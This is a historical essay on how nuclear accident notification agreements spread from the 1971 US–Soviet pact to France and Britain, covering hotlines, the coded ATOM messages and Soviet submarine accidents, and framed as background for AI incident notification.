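# How nuclear accident agreements spread to France, Britain, India and Pakistan, and what this suggests for AI incident notification

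## The 1971 US–Soviet accident agreement and how it was meant to work

In an accident agreement, two nuclear-armed states promise to guard against accidents with their nuclear weapons and to tell each other when certain ones happen. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first in Washington on 30 September 1971. France made a similar agreement with Moscow in 1976, and Britain did so in 1977. India and Pakistan promised to notify each other of such accidents in a memorandum at Lahore in 1999, and concluded their own agreement in 2007. Governments have now begun to ask whether they could warn each other in the same way of serious incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI).

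Each agreement covers one nuclear dyad, meaning a pair of nuclear-armed states that could go to war with each other. The later pairs started from the 1971 text and kept or changed its terms, so that text is worth reading closely.

### Why tell an adversary about an accident

An accidental nuclear explosion can look much like a deliberate one in its first minutes. A government that detects an unexplained flash, or a missile rising from the other side's territory, has to decide quickly whether an attack has begun, because an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive. If it mistakes an accident for an attack, it may fire at the country that had the accident, so that country has a selfish reason to explain itself quickly. The official narrative in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) lists technical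 malfunction, human failure, unauthorized action and misread incidents as possible causes of such a disaster.

The importance of an unexplained signal depends on how the other side would react to it, and in 1970 neither side was sure. *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973), an internal history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, describes an awkward exchange about this. On 27 April 1970 the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov remarked that, thanks to early-warning systems, missile silos might already be empty when an enemy attack landed. Two weeks later Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, asked whether he meant that a government should launch its missiles on a "possibly fallible reading of signals", without other evidence of an attack. A Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, privately complained that the Americans had raised the matter at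 all. Semenov then replied that he had not been talking about accidental launches, and that the Americans themselves had considered launching on warning. Smith denied it, quoted the US Secretary of Defense, who had just called the policy "a very dangerous strategy", and invited a matching Soviet statement. Semenov thanked him for the clarification, but the history records no such statement, only a Soviet delegate's later remark that his side considered the question closed.

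If either government might fire because of a radar reading, a false reading could start a war, so early word from the other side is very valuable. Accidents involving nuclear weapons were also common enough to plan for. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, has published a Pentagon list of 32 of them. No accident has ever caused a nuclear detonation, according to the Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013), so the negotiators were relying on evidence from many lesser accidents to plan for something that had not happened.

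A special working group drafted the agreement during the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). According to the National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), President Nixon decided in August 1971 to conclude it without waiting for the rest of the negotiations.

### The text, article by article

The agreement has nine short articles. Article 1 requires each party to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its arrangements against the accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons under its control. The agreement gave neither government the right to inspect the other's locks and procedures or to call them inadequate.

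Article 2 contains the central promise, a notification duty. Each party must notify the other "immediately" of an accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained incident that involves a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The trigger for this duty is narrow. A weapon that burns, leaks or goes missing does not meet it unless a detonation is possible and the event might lead to nuclear war.

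American military reporting rules show how serious an accident can be and still fall below that threshold. *U.S. Definitions of Nuclear Incidents*, an unofficial copy of rules from the early 1990s, assigns the flagword "Broken Arrow" to accidents with nuclear weapons "where a risk of nuclear war does not exist", and the first example it lists is a nuclear detonation. A more urgent flagword, "Nucflash", is for incidents that might start a war. The sample Nucflash message reports an aircraft down at coordinates in the Sea of Japan. On this reading, the threshold depends on the danger of misunderstanding rather than the physical damage, so a bomb that exploded deep inside the United States might not count, while a crash near a rival's coast might.

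Article 2 also requires the party whose weapon is involved to make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it without its causing damage.

Article 3 requires each side to notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it finds signs of interference with those systems or with related communications. This duty again applies only where the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two. In effect, a state must tell its adversary that it has detected something it cannot explain, even though it may have had no accident of its own and may suspect that adversary of attacking.

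Article 4 requires each party to notify the other in advance of a planned missile launch only if the missile will fly beyond the launching country's territory in the direction of the other party.

Article 5 covers unexplained nuclear incidents that the earlier articles do not. In these incidents, each party must act in a way that reduces the chance of the other misinterpreting its actions. Each party may also, but is not required to, inform the other or request information if it judges that the interest of averting war warrants this.

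Article 6 directs the parties to send urgent messages primarily by hotline, a standing communications link between two governments or militaries. Treaties between heads of government call this a direct communications link. Less urgent messages may go through any channel, including embassies. Article 7 provides for consultations "as mutually agreed" on how the agreement is working and on possible amendments. Under Article 8 the agreement has unlimited duration, and under Article 9 it entered into force on signature.

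### The line to Moscow

The two governments had set up their hotline under the *Memorandum of Understanding* *(1963)*, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. It was a teletype link that carried written messages. Each government promised to promptly deliver any message that arrived on it to its head of government (U.S. Department of State, 1984). A companion agreement signed the same day as the accident agreement added two satellite circuits.

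The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977), a paper prepared for the White House, describes the American end of the hotline. The main terminal was in the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, with a second near Fort Ritchie in Maryland and a third at the White House. One cable circuit ran through London and the other through Rome. Every outgoing message needed the president's approval, given directly or through one of three senior officials. Before sending it, the duty officer had to call the White House Situation Room to confirm that the text was authentic. A message of two or three sentences could still reach Moscow within five minutes. Translating an incoming Soviet message took about ten minutes more.

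Fifteen minutes is half the flight time of an intercontinental missile, and the two governments evidently thought they could send the first message faster. On 30 September 1976 they signed a protocol in Geneva, attached to the same Department of Defense paper, that replaced the first urgent message with a code. Each side kept the full text of six agreed messages on file, so the sender only had to transmit the word "ATOM" and a three-digit number. The word identified the message as a formal notification under the 1971 agreement, and the number identified the emergency. The protocol took effect on 30 March 1977. The second column of the table below matches each situation to the article whose wording it follows most closely.

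| Message | Nearest article | Situation | Information the receiver owes in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | 2 | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation | What it deems necessary |
| ATOM 222 | 3 | Warning systems have detected unidentified objects | Appropriate information, urgently |
| ATOM 333 | 3 | Someone or something is interfering with warning systems or their communications | Appropriate information, urgently |
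| ATOM 444 | 5 | A missile without a nuclear weapon has failed in flight and strayed, or may stray, in a direction open to misreading | What it deems necessary |
| ATOM 555 | 5 | The sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and wants an explanation | Appropriate information, urgently |
| ATOM 666 | 5 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred and the sender fears that the other side will misread its actions | What it deems necessary |

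Article 5 had let a worried government ask a question without obliging the other to answer it. Besides saving time, the protocol required a government that received ATOM 555 after March 1977 to ensure the "urgent transmission" of appropriate information at its disposal, though that government could still decide what was appropriate.

### An accident in Alaska

Suppose one night in 1978 a fire at an American air base in Alaska reaches a bomber loaded with nuclear bombs. After a large explosion, the base stops responding, and for several minutes nobody in Washington can tell whether one of the bombs has detonated. Soviet satellites may have detected the flash.

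Article 2 now requires the United States to notify the Soviet Union because the incident is accidental, it involves a possible detonation, and Moscow might think a war has started or fear that Washington will think so. Washington does not have to wait until it knows what happened, since a *possible* detonation is enough. Under Article 6, the notice goes by hotline. The president approves it during an emergency conference, the Pentagon duty officer confirms the approval with the Situation Room, and the operators send ATOM 111. Their counterparts in Moscow take the agreed text from the file. The text identifies an Article 2 incident and ends with a promise of details to follow.

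Those details go in a second message, in English, which Soviet translators must put into Russian. Meanwhile, under Article 2, American crews must make the remaining bombs safe. Under the protocol, the Soviet government must at once do whatever it can to reduce the risk of war, and pass on any relevant information it thinks necessary.

If the United States sends no message, the Soviet government, having seen the flash, may send ATOM 555 under Article 5, and the United States must then reply urgently. If Soviet radars also detect unidentified objects, and the sighting could create a risk of war, Article 3 requires the Soviet government to send ATOM 222 with a request for clarification.

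### No verification, no deadline and no penalty

The 1971 agreement gives neither side a way to check what the other reports. It provides for no inspectors, no right to visit the site of an accident and no duty to hand over records. It requires notice of an accident "immediately" and notice of a launch "in advance", but sets no deadline in minutes or hours. It sets no penalty for a breach, and the only forum for a complaint is the consultation under Article 7, which needs both parties' consent. Later agreements built on parts of the scheme. The 1988 agreement on missile launches, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reaffirms the 1971 duties and requires launch notices to go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices that the two governments had created in 1987.

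The agreement's light terms are defensible because each government mostly has its own reasons to comply. A government whose bomb has just exploded on its own soil does not want its rival to think that a war has begun, so it would notify the other side without an inspector forcing it to. Stricter terms would have meant opening the most secret parts of each arsenal to the other side, and it is hard to imagine either government signing that in 1971.

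The argument is strong for accidents the other side can see but much weaker for those it cannot. A government that nearly loses control of a weapon in a remote silo gains little by reporting it and reveals a weakness. That government also judges for itself whether the event "could create a risk" of war, so it can stay silent without clearly breaking the agreement. When a government does send a notice, it gives the receiver a reason to wait but cannot prove that waiting is safe, because a state about to attack could send a false notice to delay a response. A careful receiver would therefore have to weigh the message against evidence from its own radars and satellites.

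There is little public evidence of how the arrangement worked. According to the Department of Defense paper, former presidents had chosen to disclose only the hotline exchanges during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The official account printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* also lists the hotline's use during the 1973 war, and explains that in 1967 the United States used it to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet movements in the Mediterranean. Both uses concerned wars between other states, and neither was a notice of a nuclear accident.

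### What to ask of the later agreements

The 1971 agreement bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. The National Security Council memorandum shows that Nixon delayed the American signature until allies had been consulted, but consultation gave those allies no rights or duties. Britain and France had their own nuclear weapons, and if one had exploded by accident in 1972, the agreement would not have required either government to notify Moscow. The first question about each later agreement is therefore whom it binds. The next questions are what triggers notification, who decides whether an incident qualifies, and which link carries the notice, including whether it ends at a head of government's office, a foreign ministry or a military headquarters. The last is whether the agreement continues indefinitely, as in 1971, or lapses after a fixed term unless both parties extend it.

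## France and Britain sign with Moscow, 1976–1977

French officials took an interest in the US–Soviet accident agreement in September 1971, the month Washington and Moscow signed it. France concluded its own agreement with Moscow in July 1976, and Britain followed in October 1977. The British government had told Parliament that it would study the French text before deciding whether it wanted a similar agreement.

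### France asks to join, and Washington objects

Early in 1972 Hervé Alphand, the secretary-general of the French foreign ministry, told the American ambassador in Paris, Dick Watson, that France had raised the accident agreement with the Soviets and was seriously thinking of adhering to it. Adhering to a treaty means joining it on the terms its original parties have already settled.

The United States did not want France to join the US-Soviet accident agreement. Helmut Sonnenfeldt (1972), in *French Interest in Adhering to US-Soviet Accident Agreement*, explained why to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. Throughout the talks, Soviet negotiators had tried to word the text so that other states could join. The Americans had kept it "deliberately and carefully bilateral" because they suspected a scheme to isolate China. The Chinese were unlikely to sign, and if all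 the other nuclear powers had joined, China would have looked like the only one that refused to guard against accidents. Sonnenfeldt was writing on 6 March 1972, about a week after Nixon returned from Beijing, which was a bad time to embarrass the Chinese.

The other American objection was that France and the United States were allies, while the 1971 text sets out obligations between two possible enemies. If France had become a third party, it and the United States would have owed each other the same notices that each owed the Soviet Union, as if they too might go to war over a misread accident. Sonnenfeldt thought that allies should not have an agreement identical to one between antagonists, especially while Washington and Paris were holding their own talks on nuclear safety. The wording would also have needed work, because a duty to announce missile launches "in the direction of the other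 party" is unclear when there are three parties.

Sonnenfeldt did not think that Washington could stop the French from making a separate deal with Moscow, or that it should try if they saw the subject as "a matter of either security or self-respect, or both". He worried more about offending them. President Georges Pompidou was already irritated by American monetary policy, and the State Department had telegraphed Ambassador Watson without White House clearance, telling him to have the French take the question up in Washington. Sonnenfeldt therefore drafted a personal message from Kissinger to Watson, dated 11 March. It left the French entirely free to negotiate with the Soviets and offered to share American experience with them, but it asked Watson to make sure that Pompidou understood why Washington opposed French adherence to the existing agreement. A directive of the same date told officials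 to take no initiative, and to prepare a frank statement of the American reasons in case the French raised the matter again.

The State Department's telegram also mentions "UK queries on this same question of accession". Britain had therefore asked about joining the agreement by March 1972, more than four years before any British minister discussed the French text in Parliament.

These papers partly settle who proposed the French agreement. France raised the subject with Moscow by early 1972 at the latest, and the Soviet government had already been trying to open the text to others. But the papers end four years before the final letters, so they cannot show which foreign ministry suggested the form the agreement took in 1976, or why the agreement took so long. They do help explain why France ended up with a separate agreement. Washington had objected to a third signature on its own treaty,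 but not to a new treaty between Paris and Moscow.

### The letters of 16 July 1976

Jean Sauvagnargues, the French foreign minister, and Andrei Gromyko, his Soviet counterpart, exchanged identical letters on 16 July 1976, each accepting the terms. According to the editors' note in *France-Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1977), a reprint by the American Society of International Law, the exchange itself constitutes the agreement. In 1971, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a single document. Governments often exchange letters when they want a binding commitment without the formalities of a full treaty.

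France and the Soviet Union then made their agreement public together. In the *Letter dated 2 August 1976 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (United Nations, 1976), the French and Soviet missions in New York jointly sent the texts to the President of the Security Council. The UN issued the letter two days later as document S/12161.

France and the Soviet Union already had a hotline for urgent messages between their capitals. They had agreed on it in 1966, the year Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated military command. For ten years, therefore, a French president had been able to warn the Kremlin of an accident if he chose to, and in the 1976 letters France promised to do so.

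The American papers of 1972 and the published treaty records contain no French or Soviet account of the motives behind the letters, so the motives have to be inferred from what each government was trying to do elsewhere. In *Beyond the Bilateral*, a history from the PIR Center in Moscow, Zubenko (2025) writes that France and Britain both built nuclear arsenals to gain political weight and autonomy in a world dominated by the United States and the Soviet Union. France kept more distance from Washington than Britain did. It had opposed American plans for a shared NATO nuclear force, and de Gaulle had wanted a three-power directorate of France, the United States and Britain.

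The Soviet Union had been trying to bring French and British weapons into its arms talks with the United States. Moscow argued that they should count toward the Western total because a missile from a French submarine would do the same damage as one from an American submarine. According to Zubenko, Soviet diplomats raised the point in the first round of SALT, pressed it harder in the second, and put less weight on it after Leonid Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford reached their main understandings at Vladivostok in 1974. Paris and London had refused throughout, because their forces were still small and they did not want ceilings that might tie them to American war plans.

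An accident agreement avoided what the French disliked about arms control. It set no limit on weapons and, if it resembled the 1971 text, let each government judge its own safeguards. It also gave France a nuclear agreement with Moscow in its own name, which it had missed in 1971. Moscow got a direct nuclear commitment from a Western power that had refused to be counted in SALT. This interpretation of the two governments' interests fits the timing, but documents from the French or Soviet foreign ministry could still prove it wrong.

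### London takes fifteen months

The surviving British record is mainly a series of short written parliamentary answers to Frank Allaun, a Labour backbencher. On 8 July 1976, eight days before the French and Soviet ministers exchanged their letters, he asked the Foreign Secretary whether Britain would now propose a similar agreement. Roy Hattersley, a Foreign Office minister, replied that the government looked forward to studying the Franco-Soviet agreement "when it is concluded" and would then consider whether a similar one was desirable (Hansard, 1976).

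British officials had already put questions to Washington in 1972, although Hattersley's reply makes the government sound new to the subject. By 1976, however, Britain faced a different choice. The Americans had raised objections to its joining their treaty, and the French were about to provide an example of a separate agreement between a smaller nuclear power and Moscow.

Allaun tried again on 17 November 1976, four months after the letters. According to Hansard, he described the French agreement as one to reduce the risk of an accidental nuclear attack and to warn the other side immediately, by hotline, if such an accident occurred. David Owen, then Minister of State at the Foreign Office, replied that he would tell Allaun when the government had completed "their consideration of an initiative of this kind".

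Allaun then asked the Ministry of Defence, which told him nothing new. Hansard (1977) records that on 13 January 1977 the Defence Secretary, Fred Mulley, said he had nothing to add to Owen's answer, which was a promise to let Allaun know. Hansard for 7 March records that Mulley's junior minister, John Gilbert, had nothing to add to Mulley's answer.

In these two questions, Allaun asked for one agreement like the American ones, to prevent a nuclear war from starting by accident, and another like the French one, to prevent the accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. This distinction followed the titles of the existing agreements, and it matters for what Britain eventually signed.

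Mulley gave a fuller reply on 22 March 1977, after Allaun complained that six months had passed since the agreement between the Soviet Union and the United States. The main accident agreement was by then more than five years old, so Allaun may have meant the protocol of September 1976, which introduced the coded "ATOM" messages. According to Hansard, Mulley said that the implications of "an initiative for a treaty on the prevention of accidental nuclear war" required "the fullest consideration by all those concerned", and that this took time.

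That sentence contains the only reason for delay in any of the five answers, and its wording may also show how far the work had gone. Britain signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Accidental Nuclear War* with the Soviet Union almost seven months later, on 10 October 1977, and Mulley had used nearly the same words as its title in March. He may have been paraphrasing Allaun, or officials may already have had a draft or at least a working title. His talk of "an initiative", like Owen's, suggests that ministers expected London to make the proposal. If Moscow had made an offer by then, they did not mention it.

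Mulley did not say who "all those concerned" were. The Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence must have been among them, and the United States probably was too, because British nuclear forces depended closely on American ones. Zubenko recounts that the United States supplied Britain with Polaris missiles under the Nassau Agreement of 1962. They entered service in 1968 on four British-built submarines carrying 16 missiles each. Since 1957 British defence policy had treated the country's nuclear weapons as a contribution to American plans, but kept operational control in London. A promise to tell Moscow about an accident with one of those missiles would have meant revealing something about an American design. It would also have affected NATO, since Britain presented its force to the alliance as part of the common defence.

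Nixon had also set a precedent for consulting by delaying the American signature in 1971 until the allies had given their views. All of this makes it likely that Britain consulted Washington, but the evidence is circumstantial, and none of the ministers' answers mentions an ally.

The answers do not explain what persuaded Britain to sign either. Mulley called Owen the Minister of State in January and the Secretary of State in March, because Owen had become Foreign Secretary in between. Owen had been handling the question in November, and he was in charge of the whole department when Britain signed. He may have wanted an early result with Moscow and sped up the agreement. It is equally possible that officials would have finished their review at the same time under anyone else.

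### How the terms compare with 1971

Britain chose a more formal instrument than France had. It was an agreement between the British and Soviet governments, published in the British Treaty Series as Cmnd. 7072 (UK Parliament, 1978, *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*). Like the American text, it is divided into articles.

British ministers later summarised both agreements in Parliament. Peter Blaker, a defence minister, gave the fullest summary in December 1982. He told MPs that the United States, Britain and France all had bilateral agreements with the Soviet Union on "reciprocal procedures for the notification of accidental release of a nuclear weapon", and that the procedures involved the hotline (Hansard, 1982). The table compares his summary and Allaun's with the 1971 text.

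| | US–Soviet, 1971 | French–Soviet, 1976 | British–Soviet, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | One signed agreement in nine articles | Two identical letters between foreign ministers | One signed agreement in articles |
| Aim given in the title | Reducing the risk of outbreak of nuclear war | Preventing the accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons | Preventing accidental nuclear war |
| Event that calls for notice | A possible detonation, or an alarm on warning systems, that could create a risk of nuclear war | An accidental attack (Allaun); an accidental release (Blaker) | An accidental release (Blaker) |
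| Link for urgent notices | Washington–Moscow hotline, agreed in 1963 | Paris–Moscow hotline, agreed in 1966 | London–Moscow hotline, agreed in 1967 |

The French title repeats a phrase from the American agreement. The 1971 preamble, reproduced in CVCE's *Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on measures* (1971), describes "measures to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons" as one part of a wider effort to avert nuclear war. France and the Soviet Union made those measures their whole subject. The British title returns to the wider subject by naming the war that an accident might start. In Allaun's terms, Britain had chosen a title closer to the American model than to the French.

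However, titles are weak evidence of what triggers a notice. The title of the 1971 agreement mentions neither accidents nor unauthorized use, although its articles cover both. So the British title, which mentions only accidents, does not show that the agreement excluded unauthorized use.

Blaker's phrase "accidental release" could also mislead. In ordinary speech it suggests that a bomb has dropped or a missile has flown, but the American agreement can require notification when neither has happened. Blaker was describing all three agreements at once and was clearly not stating the legal test in any of them.

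His account of the American agreement omits the duties to report unidentified objects on warning systems, give advance notice of missile launches and make a damaged weapon harmless, all of which are in the 1971 text. The absence of these duties from his account of the French and British agreements is therefore not evidence that those agreements dropped them. Only the wording of S/12161 and Cmnd. 7072 can settle that.

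Some of the missing clauses would in any case have mattered less to a smaller power. The duty to report unidentified objects matters only to a government that runs missile warning systems or receives data from an ally that does. The launch clause would rarely have applied to French or British tests over the Atlantic, because those missiles flew away from the Soviet Union. But the duty to make a weapon harmless would have mattered as much to France and Britain as to the United States, because a warhead is equally dangerous whatever the size of the arsenal it comes from.

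The evidence is better on how long the British agreement was to last. In March 1987 Britain and the Soviet Union signed another agreement, to improve their hotline. Its preamble takes into account "the obligations set out in Article I" of the 1977 agreement (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1987, *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*). Both governments therefore still treated the 1977 agreement as in force more than nine years after signing it. That fits the unlimited duration of the 1971 text, but a long fixed term or a renewal would also explain it.

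The same preamble cites Article I, which hints at what that article contains. It may be a promise to maintain safeguards, as in the American counterpart. If so, the two governments regarded a faster hotline as one of those safeguards by 1987. Article I might instead contain the notification duty, and the reason for citing it would then be even clearer, because a better hotline makes it easier to notify the other side at once.

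Each of the three agreements was between a Western government and the Soviet Union rather than between Western allies. The MP who prompted Blaker's 1982 summary had asked about procedures between Britain, other NATO members and the countries on NATO's borders. Blaker replied with the agreements that Washington, London and Paris each had with the Soviet Union. A French accident might have frightened the British as much as the Soviets, but the 1976 letters entitled only the Soviets to a warning. Sonnenfeldt's reasoning explains why this troubled nobody, since allies were in constant contact and were not expected to mistake each other's accidents for attacks.

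### Safeguard or gesture

Suppose that in 1978 a fire breaks out on a British Polaris submarine at its base in Scotland, and for some minutes the crew cannot rule out a nuclear explosion. Before October 1977, the Prime Minister could have sent the Kremlin a message over the teleprinter link that the two governments agreed to set up in 1967. Now he has promised to send one if the event meets the agreement's trigger, using the same equipment and the same people at each end. John Stanley, another defence minister, described the change in similarly modest terms. He said in Hansard (1984) that Britain had reliable communications, including the London–Moscow hotline, for any event open to misinterpretation, and that the 1977 agreement "further clarified" the arrangements with the Soviet Union.

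A clarified arrangement is still worth having in an emergency. Without one, officials in London would first have to decide whether to tell Moscow at all, and someone would object that a warning exposed a weakness. A standing promise settles most of that argument in advance. It also lets officials in Moscow know that such a message may come and what it is for. Blaker spoke of "elaborate procedures" behind the three agreements, which suggests that British officials had worked out more than a general pledge. But he was defending the government against critics of new American missiles in Europe, so he had a strong reason to make the procedures sound reassuring.

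The practical case for separate agreements was strongest where British and French forces were most independent. Zubenko explains that British officials justified their weapons partly by saying that they gave NATO a separate centre of decision in Europe, which Soviet planners would have to take into account. This independence also meant that Soviet planners had to allow for a separate source of accidents. If a missile had risen from the Atlantic without warning, the American president could have told Moscow that it was not American, but only London or Paris could have explained what had gone wrong on one of their submarines. Neither government had promised to do so before 1976.

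A good deal of evidence nonetheless supports the other reading, in which the agreements were gestures of détente, the easing of tension between the two blocs in the 1970s, and marks of status for the smaller nuclear powers. France was interested in the American treaty as soon as it was signed, before seeing how it worked in practice. It also asked to join the treaty as an equal party with the two superpowers, when it could have gone straight to a private arrangement with Moscow. After signing its own agreement, France joined the Soviet Union in sending the letters to the Security Council, although a hotline doesn't need publicity to work. Governments often publish their treaties through the UN, and other states had a legitimate interest in this one, so the publicity alone proves little. Together with the 1972 request to join the American treaty, however, it suggests that France wanted other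 states to notice the agreement, as well as wanting the agreement itself.

The slow pace also counts against a purely practical motive. More than four years passed between Alphand's remarks and France's exchange of letters with Moscow. Britain had been asking questions since 1972 but took almost fifteen months longer than France. Neither government acted as though it had an urgent danger to address. American objections and allied consultation could explain part of the delay, but not easily all of it, since the message drafted for Kissinger in March 1972 left France free to negotiate with Moscow at once.

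Status probably counted for more in Paris than in London. France had kept out of NATO's military command and wanted to deal with Moscow in its own name, and even the American official who opposed its request recognised self-respect as a possible motive. The British government got no such prestige from being second. Its ministers avoided the subject for months, and Hansard (1978) shows that the Foreign Office minister Evan Luard gave this agreement a single sentence when he listed the country's arms agreements in January 1978. Britain looks more like a cautious government that found a precedent it could easily follow, checked it with the people it would affect, and saw no good reason to refuse.

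The agreements were also useful to Moscow even if no accident ever occurred. Soviet negotiators had failed to write a treaty that other nuclear powers could join or to get French and British missiles counted in SALT. By the end of 1977 they had commitments from both governments, though in separate documents that did not limit any weapons.

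## The French and British agreements in practice, 1978–2026

No government appears to have published a notice sent under the French agreement of 1976 or the British agreement of 1977. There is better evidence about the upkeep of the London–Moscow hotline and about whom governments told after several submarine accidents.

### The hotlines to London and Paris

According to Hansard (1984), Sir Anthony Kershaw asked what procedures Britain had with all the other nuclear-armed countries for reporting the accidental release of a weapon. In his answer to Parliament in July 1984, John Stanley cited the 1977 agreement with the Soviet Union but no agreement with any other country.

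Britain and the Soviet Union replaced their hotline equipment three years later. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement on the Improvement of the Direct Communications Link* (1987) provided for an encrypted facsimile link to replace the teleprinter between the Prime Minister's residence and the Kremlin. A teleprinter sends only typed characters, but a facsimile machine can also send maps and diagrams, which would help a government explain where a stray missile was heading. Britain was following the United States, where President Reagan had proposed adding facsimile to the Washington–Moscow hotline in May 1983.

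The new link was to run over satellite and cable channels. The ministers who signed the agreement, Geoffrey Howe and Eduard Shevardnadze, left nearly all the technical decisions to agencies that each government would name. Those agencies would choose the equipment, write the operating rules and agree on later changes to hardware and software. They would record their decisions in minutes signed by their experts, so they could update the line without a new treaty. London would transmit in English and Moscow in Russian, and each side would translate the messages it received.

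Each government paid for its own equipment and for the part of the line on its own territory. The two governments shared the cost of the international stretches and adapting the terminals equally. Either side could build parts of the system and deliver them to the other. Once the new link worked, the agencies could agree to close the teleprinter, and neither government would owe the other anything for it. The preamble mentions the "positive experience gained" in running the old line since 1967, but gives no example of a message sent over it.

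The French line was older. The Independent's *Pipped by France over hot line to Moscow* describes how British officials spent three months of 1966 debating whether to propose a hotline of their own. They worried that they would be embarrassed if they dropped the idea and France then got one. On 29 June the Guardian reported that France had agreed on a teleprinter link between the Élysée Palace and the Kremlin. Michael Palliser, an official at 10 Downing Street, wrote a few weeks later that for the French it had been a simple "political decision".

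A French counterpart to the 1987 upgrade is hard to trace. France may have modernised its line under an agreement that attracted little attention abroad or through unpublished technical arrangements, or it may have kept the teleprinter longer.

### K-219, October 1986

On 3 October 1986, missile fuel leaked into a launch tube on the Soviet submarine K-219 and exploded. The submarine was on patrol north of Bermuda with 16 ballistic missiles, 16 torpedoes and about 30 nuclear warheads, according to the National Security Archive (2016). Three men died in the blast and fire. A fourth, Sergei Preminin, died after he shut down the reactors by hand and could not get out of the reactor compartment. A Soviet merchant ship began towing the submarine, but the line broke and K-219 sank on 6 October.

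The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1986) reports that Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev sent Reagan a message two hours before Tass, the official Soviet news agency, made the fire public. Moscow assured the White House that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental missile launch or radioactive contamination. Reagan offered help, and his spokesman praised the Soviet government for its speed.

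Sources disagree about the date of the message, so it is unclear how quickly Moscow sent it. The National Security Archive dates it to 3 October, the day of the explosion, but Reagan (1986), in *Diary Entry*, recorded the news under 4 October and added, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." The diary is better evidence of when Reagan himself heard, though his officials could have received the message some hours earlier. If it arrived on the 4th, Moscow may have taken most of a day to send a notice that the 1971 agreement, had it applied, would have required "immediately".

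It is unclear whether the 1971 agreement applied. An explosion in a missile tube off the American coast comes close to its main trigger, a possible detonation that could lead to war, and Gorbachev's assurances about explosions and launches addressed the fears the agreement was meant to calm. But the published accounts do not mention the agreement or its coded "ATOM" messages. They give other reasons for Moscow's openness. The Soviet government had damaged its reputation five months earlier by hiding the scale of the Chernobyl reactor accident, and Western diplomats told the Monitor that Moscow wanted to keep relations steady until Gorbachev's upcoming meeting with Reagan at Reykjavik.

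*Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), the minutes of a meeting of the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, supports that explanation. The committee met on 6 October, after the submarine had sunk. Gorbachev told his colleagues that the quick notice had been useful. He said that Reagan had thanked them, and that the Americans had offered assistance and announced that their aircraft would be in the area. He also passed on a remark, by someone the translators identify as Raúl Castro, that people used to learn of such accidents from the American media. Gorbachev proposed reporting the sinking in the same way as the fire.

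His colleagues then discussed how much to say. Gorbachev first suggested telling the recipients that experts thought contamination was possible at great depth after some time. Andrei Gromyko wanted to add that it would not be dangerous. Gorbachev then proposed saying only that experts were studying the consequences, and the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, preferred this vaguer wording. The head of the navy, Vladimir Chernavin, told the meeting that a nuclear explosion was impossible but that up to 40 kilograms of conventional explosive might go off and scatter plutonium. Corrosion would also release radioactivity slowly, though it would not reach the surface. By the end, Gorbachev wanted the message to say that there was no threat of a nuclear explosion or of any contamination. He also wanted it to mention further "organizational and technical measures", to discourage the Americans from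 raising the wreck.

Chernavin's estimate implied little danger to the outside world, so the simplified version wasn't a serious deception. But in less than a day of discussion, an expert's qualified judgment had become a flat assurance, and a recipient could not have known about the original qualification.

The Politburo resolved to inform the Americans, the leaders of the socialist countries, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Soviet public. Britain and France were not on the list, although both had accident agreements with Moscow. The British government did know about the accident. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's catalogue entry *Soviet Union (Soviet nuclear submarine accident)* describes a Prime Minister's Office file on Soviet submarine accidents that begins on 4 October 1986. The government has kept the file closed, so it is unclear whether Britain first heard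 from Moscow, Washington or Tass.

Six weeks later Stanley told Parliament only that the Soviet authorities had "announced" the loss. In the same answer, recorded in Hansard (1986), he said his department believed a Soviet attack submarine had also sunk in April 1970 and that, as far as it knew, Moscow had never announced that loss. Compared with 1970, the handling of K-219 was a big change in Soviet policy toward publicity and toward Washington. Nothing published so far connects that change to the agreements with Paris and London.

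### A message to Thatcher, April 1989

The Soviet Union came closest to notifying Britain two and a half years later, when the Soviet nuclear submarine *Komsomolets* caught fire and sank in the Norwegian Sea on 7 April 1989. Gorbachev was flying home from a visit to Britain. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Sub Radiation Peril, Soviets Say*, he went straight to the Kremlin, heard from naval and nuclear specialists, and sent short messages to the leaders of Norway, Britain and the United States.

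Paul Flynn, a Labour MP, asked what the Soviet government had told Britain, when, and through which channels. Lynda Chalker, a Foreign Office minister, replied, according to Hansard, that a message from Gorbachev to Margaret Thatcher had arrived in the early hours of 8 April. In it, Gorbachev assured Thatcher that no radioactivity had leaked and that he expected none to. Chalker did not say whether the message had come over the hotline. At about 5.45 that morning, British time, the Soviet representative in Vienna gave the IAEA similar but more detailed information, and the British representative's office relayed it to London an hour later.

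Thatcher's reply thanked Gorbachev for informing her and congratulated him on the visit, according to the catalogue entry for the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *MT letter to President Gorbachev* (2018). The two leaders had just met and were on good terms, which alone could explain why Gorbachev wrote.

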